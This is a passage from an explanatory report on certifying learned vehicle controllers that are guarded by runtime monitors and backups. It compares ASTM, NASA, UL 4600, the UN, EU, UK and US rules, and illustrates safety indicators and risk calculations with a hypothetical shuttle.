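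Compliance leaves other parts of the safety case open. ASTM excludes hardware and software integration from the standard, although a correct monitor can still disturb the control software at that stage. The standard recommends an acceptable false-alarm rate but leaves the number to the designer, and it sets no general limit on missed hazards. The clause on a backup that is out of order is weakly worded. It is one of the numbered requirements, but it states only that the backup "should" inform the monitor. The shuttle's developers would do well to treat it as mandatory.

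### Whether a monitor excuses the function it watches

ASTM's standard presents runtime assurance as an alternative or a complement to design-time assurance of the complex function. Brat and Pai found that NASA's recommendations mostly agree with the standard but differ on this point. Under NASA's recommendations, adding a monitor does not relieve the developer of any duty to assure the function itself.

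ASTM's reasoning starts from normal aviation practice, in which engineers assess the risk of each component failing and assure it to a matching level. Some components lack the necessary records, for example because a supplier will not release its source code. For others, such as learned software, nobody knows how to produce those records. Bounding what such a component can do to the aircraft offers a way to use it anyway. Nagarajan and colleagues say this approach allows functions that regulators would otherwise never accept. It also lets developers improve the function after certification without repeating most of the certification work.

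Brat and Pai reply that developers must demonstrate the safety of the whole integrated system. Assuring the function gives defence in depth against hazardous interactions that may appear only once the parts work together. They also point to ASTM's own warning that designers should not use runtime assurance "as a substitute for poor complex function design". They argue that no one can judge whether a design is poor without assurance objectives, so the warning makes sense only if those objectives still apply.

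The shuttle's risk calculation supports NASA on the main point, because it shows that a controller's failure rate still matters even when a good monitor reduces the consequences. The example assumed one dangerous controller failure in 10,000 hours, and the total was 3.1 accidents per million hours. If a careless design failed dangerously once in 100 hours, with the same monitor and backup, missed hazards would cause 10 accidents per million hours and failed failovers would cause another 100. The other two causes would still add 2, for a total of 112.

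But the calculation requires evidence of how often the controller fails, which is less than meeting the full set of objectives for conventional flight software. Requiring a neural network to meet all those objectives could amount to banning it, and Brat and Pai acknowledge that machine learning raises unsolved assurance problems with or without a monitor. ASTM does recommend enough design, testing and validation for the complex function to perform as intended. Nagarajan and colleagues also cite earlier work on autopilots that gave partial credit for whatever assurance the developers had already done. So the two positions differ less in practice than in principle, but neither settles how much evidence about the function is enough.

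The disagreement matters most after an upgrade. ASTM counts being able to redesign the function quickly as a benefit, but the developer would then have to retest the monitor with the new version, as Terrosi and colleagues recommend for learned components.

### Aviation regulators

ASTM noted in 2021 that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. Its standard F3269-21 was meant to help fill that gap. A US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employee co-wrote the paper on the draft standard and contributed an example, but that does not make the standard FAA policy. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan for developing methods and does not give applicants a ready means of compliance. The FAA's European counterpart, EASA, opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025.

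Developers therefore have to agree with the regulator on the role of a monitor. NASA deliberately leaves the choice of techniques to them, on the grounds that applicants and regulators must decide together what satisfies the regulations. For the integrated system, Brat and Pai recommend following the FAA's existing advisory circular on fail-safe design. An advisory circular describes one acceptable way to comply with a regulation, but only the regulation is binding.

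Europe's rules for medium-risk drone flights leave more room for runtime assurance because the requirements depend on each mission's risk. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German design for a cargo drone that flies low over unpopulated land. Its monitor checks whether the drone has crossed a virtual boundary, called a geofence, and if it has, the backup ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. The safety claim is limited and fairly easy to test because it requires only that the monitor have a trustworthy position and that the backup bring the drone down, though the argument still depends on the land below being empty.

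The drafters' example, a learning autopilot for small aircraft, has two backups. A conventional function takes over first, and the pilot can then disengage the autopilot or take the controls. The Uber crash in Tempe shows why a developer should not count a person as a backup without evidence that they will respond in time.

### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

For road vehicles, the best-known voluntary standard on safety cases is UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020 and revised since. Under the standard, a developer sets out claims, arguments and evidence covering the vehicle's whole life, including maintenance, software updates and the behaviour of people who are not driving. The standard gives long lists of hazards and topics, which the developer must either address or justify leaving out, and it calls for an independent assessment of the result. It does not prescribe a type of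 sensor or a minimum number of test miles.

The lists reduce the chance that a team forgets something. For the shuttle, they would lead the team to consider degraded sensors, failed backups and what happens to passengers after a stop. However, UL 4600 does not set an acceptable level of risk, so a safety case can conform to it even if a regulator would reject the vehicle.

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. It is a technical specification, which ISO publishes when a full international standard would be premature. Like UL 4600, it is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

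### The United Nations rules

The largest legal change came on 24 June 2026, when a United Nations forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. It adopted the same rules in two versions because its members belong to two different agreements.

Countries in the older agreement, from 1958, recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell a vehicle approved in one country in the others without further checks. Their version is UN Regulation No. 185. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* quotes an official who expects it to enter into force in January 2027, so as of early December 2026 it does not yet bind manufacturers. The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. It takes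 effect only through each country's own lawmaking.

NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a request for comments from the US road safety regulator, summarises the draft, which requires manufacturers to submit a valid safety case. They also need a safety management system (their procedures for finding and controlling risks), suitable test environments, and the ability to monitor vehicles after deployment. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the official record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

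The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, also in GlobalAutoRegs, would leave manufacturers to explain how they apply it. For instance, they could compare the vehicle with a model of a reference driver or with crash data from a population of drivers. The guidance would not presume either approach is better. This flexibility suits new designs, but two manufacturers could meet the same benchmark with quite different claims. According to a draft in GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance explains the rules without adding obligations.

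The rules call the end state of a failover a "mitigated risk condition". Working papers from autumn 2026 in GlobalAutoRegs (2026) show that officials are still discussing how to define this condition, how to assess its risk and what the vehicle must do afterwards. A British paper lists requirements that have no specific assessment in the regulation, and assessments that match no requirement. An assessor could therefore approve a vehicle without examining every claim the rules require.

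Reporting has a similar gap. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the standards body SAE points out that manufacturers must report a vehicle's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place or a conflict with other traffic on the way there. Under that reading, a robotaxi that stops across a dark junction, as Waymo's did in San Francisco, may count as having completed its failover. The shuttle's developers should therefore record where each failover ended and what happened on the way, even if they aren't required to.

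The British delegation has also suggested possible requirements for vehicles whose expected remote support does not arrive. These would address the assumption that failed in the San Francisco power cut. They are so far only a proposal for the next phase of the work.

### Europe, Britain and the United States

The European Union already has a binding regulation, adopted in 2022, on how authorities approve fully automated vehicles. It covers minimal risk manoeuvres, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service reporting. UN regulations can enter EU approval law either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025), so the UN vote alone does not determine which text a European manufacturer will have to follow.

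Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an authorisation system and aims for automated vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Much of the detail depends on later regulations, and the government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. TRL's *Safety Monitoring Framework*, part of the research for that system, proposes that the manufacturer write a manual for safe operation and that the operator use it in a "deployment safety case" for a particular service. Separating the vehicle from its use in this way would suit the shuttle, since a new route can invalidate the evidence even if the vehicle hasn't changed. Operators have no duty to follow TRL's proposal.

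No US federal standard yet requires a safety case for automated driving. NHTSA enforces vehicle standards and crash reporting, and can order recalls. As a party to the 1998 agreement, the United States is expected to consider adopting the UN rules, but it can decline if it gives written notice of the reason.

The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would require a safety case by law. A House subcommittee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Congress was still debating a federal framework that summer, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. One obstacle is that federal vehicle standards must "be stated in objective terms", a requirement that courts enforce strictly, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous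 Vehicles*. It is much harder to write an objective standard for whether an argument is convincing than for a braking distance.

NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance for the first time since 2017. Possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. The public can comment until the end of July 2027. Holland & Knight (2026) also report a three-year, $5 million partnership with an SAE affiliate to develop a national performance standard. Until one of these efforts produces a rule, an American developer's safety case depends mostly on its own policy, its partners' demands and state law.

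The position in early December 2026 is roughly as follows:

| Text | Force | Bearing on monitors and failover |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269-21 | Voluntary standard | Detailed requirements for each component |
| NASA's recommendations | Research guidance | Detailed, with continued assurance of the monitored function |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | A safety case that covers faults, degraded operation and updates |
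| ISO/TS 5083 | Voluntary specification | Design and testing of automated driving |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Binding where countries apply it, once in force | Safety case, audited management and reporting in service |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Binding only through national law | The same substance |
| EU regulation of 2022 | Binding | Approval rules, including minimal risk manoeuvres |
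| UK act of 2024 | Binding, with detailed rules to follow | Authorisation of vehicles and duties on operators |
| NHTSA's new guidance | Voluntary, in preparation | Possible chapters on safety cases and remote assistance |

### Indicators that test the case

Approval rests on predictions about how the vehicle will behave, which can be checked once it is in service. In UL 4600, a safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. The number of emergency stops that end too close to an obstacle is an indicator, unlike the number of kilometres driven, because too many such stops contradict the claim that the shuttle switches in time.

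With invented thresholds, the shuttle's case might include these:

| Claim | Indicator | Reassess when |
|---|---|---|
| The handover happens in time. | Distance left after each emergency stop | Any stop leaves less than two metres. |
| False alarms are rare enough. | Unnecessary emergency stops, as judged from recordings | The rate is clearly above one per 1,000 hours. |
| The controller rarely fails dangerously. | Justified interventions by the monitor | The rate is clearly above one per 10,000 hours. |
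| The backup is available. | Results of the brake test before each trip | Failures exceed the rate assumed in the case. |
| Help arrives within 30 minutes. | Waiting time after each stop | Any crew takes longer. |

The third indicator counts only the failures that the monitor detected, so someone also has to review recordings in which it raised no alarm, preferably with data from another sensor.

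Such checks depend on data from the vehicle. Brat and Pai recommend recording whatever later analysis of the monitor will need. They also suggest including the assurance argument itself in what the system monitors, where possible. If a claim assumes light rain, for example, the record should show when the rain was heavier and which conclusions no longer applied.

Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators, available only after harm has occurred. Leading indicators, such as near misses, are more frequent and can give earlier warning. A European Commission paper from October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, tested two leading indicators on a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. They were the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time to collision, which is how long the vehicles would take to collide at their current speeds.

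The paper measured how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Distance scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832. These are good results for such simple measurements, but they come from SHRP2, a study of human drivers. An automated vehicle may keep a generous distance and still crash for another reason, such as failing to recognise a person lying on the road.

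Even an indicator with a good score can produce many false warnings when crashes are rare. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of the stretches of driving that end in a crash and 20% of those that don't, which would be consistent with a score of about 0.88. If one stretch in 10,000 ends in a crash, the indicator flags about 2,000 harmless stretches for each crash. A single warning would therefore be weak evidence of a coming crash, but the indicator could still show that a fleet follows other vehicles more closely after an update.

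### Updating confidence and responding to change

Thresholds say when to look again, but developers may also want to know how much confidence a claim has lost. Bayes' rule provides a way to calculate it. Suppose the shuttle's developers are 90% confident that only 1% of failovers fail, and think there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 5%. In service, two of the first 40 failovers fail. This result has a probability of about 5.3% if the failure rate is 1%, and 27.8% if it is 5%. The updated confidence in the original claim is

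(0.9 × 0.053) / (0.9 × 0.053 + 0.1 × 0.278) ≈ 63%.

After two failures, a safety case that needed 90% confidence in the claim no longer has it, even though the failures do not refute the claim. The developers should lower the speed or restrict the route while they investigate, without waiting for enough accidents to be statistically conclusive.

The calculation is easy, but its inputs are hard to get right. It assumes that failovers are independent, that conditions don't change, and that only two failure rates are possible. If both failures happened in the same hailstorm, they are better evidence about failovers in hail than about the average failover. The safety case also has to specify how a weaker claim affects the claims above it. Sljivo and colleagues, who connected monitors to a rover's safety case, had not yet automated this step.

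Tools for assessing automated road vehicles in service are at an early stage. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes safety assessment during use as still "conceptual, not yet operational" and introduces CERTAIN, an EU-funded project that is building a system for in-service monitoring and reporting. The existing method, periodic inspection, was designed for simpler vehicles and cannot track software changes between visits.

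An update is a reason to reopen the safety case before any data arrive. Regulators differ on how much they should check themselves. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed to the UN group that manufacturers control AI through an audited management system covering training data, testing and changes to models. Manufacturers would then not need a fresh approval for each new model, which would save a lot of work where updates are frequent. But an audit of procedures cannot show whether the monitor still catches the new controller's mistakes, so the manufacturer's own rules would have to require testing the monitor and controller together.

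### Why an uneventful record is weak evidence

A fleet may drive for years without an accident and hardly ever use its failover. If the shuttles complete 20,000 hours without an accident, and the controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, the fleet would have needed the failover only about twice. The table excludes other causes of accidents.

| Share of needed failovers that fail | Probability of 20,000 hours without an accident |
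|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 100% | 14% |

About one fleet in seven would have a perfect record even if its failover never worked. A perfect record is also nearly useless for telling a good failover from a mediocre one. A reviewer who initially considered failure rates of 1% and 10% equally likely would be only 54% confident in the lower rate after seeing that record. Seeing 20 successful failovers in representative tests instead would make the reviewer 87% confident.

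The accident-free record is weaker evidence about the failover when the controller is more reliable. If the controller failed once per 100,000 hours on average, a fleet with a useless failover would still have an 82% chance of completing the 20,000 hours without an accident. Hours driven before the latest retraining are even weaker evidence.

False alarms provide some information because each one exercises the switch and the brakes, but most occur on a clear road, where stopping is easy. They can show that the backup was available, but they reveal little about whether it works on a wet bend with a cyclist ahead. To test that, the developers have to trigger failovers deliberately, on a test track and in the situations where the controller is known to fail, and repeat those tests for as long as the shuttles are in service.
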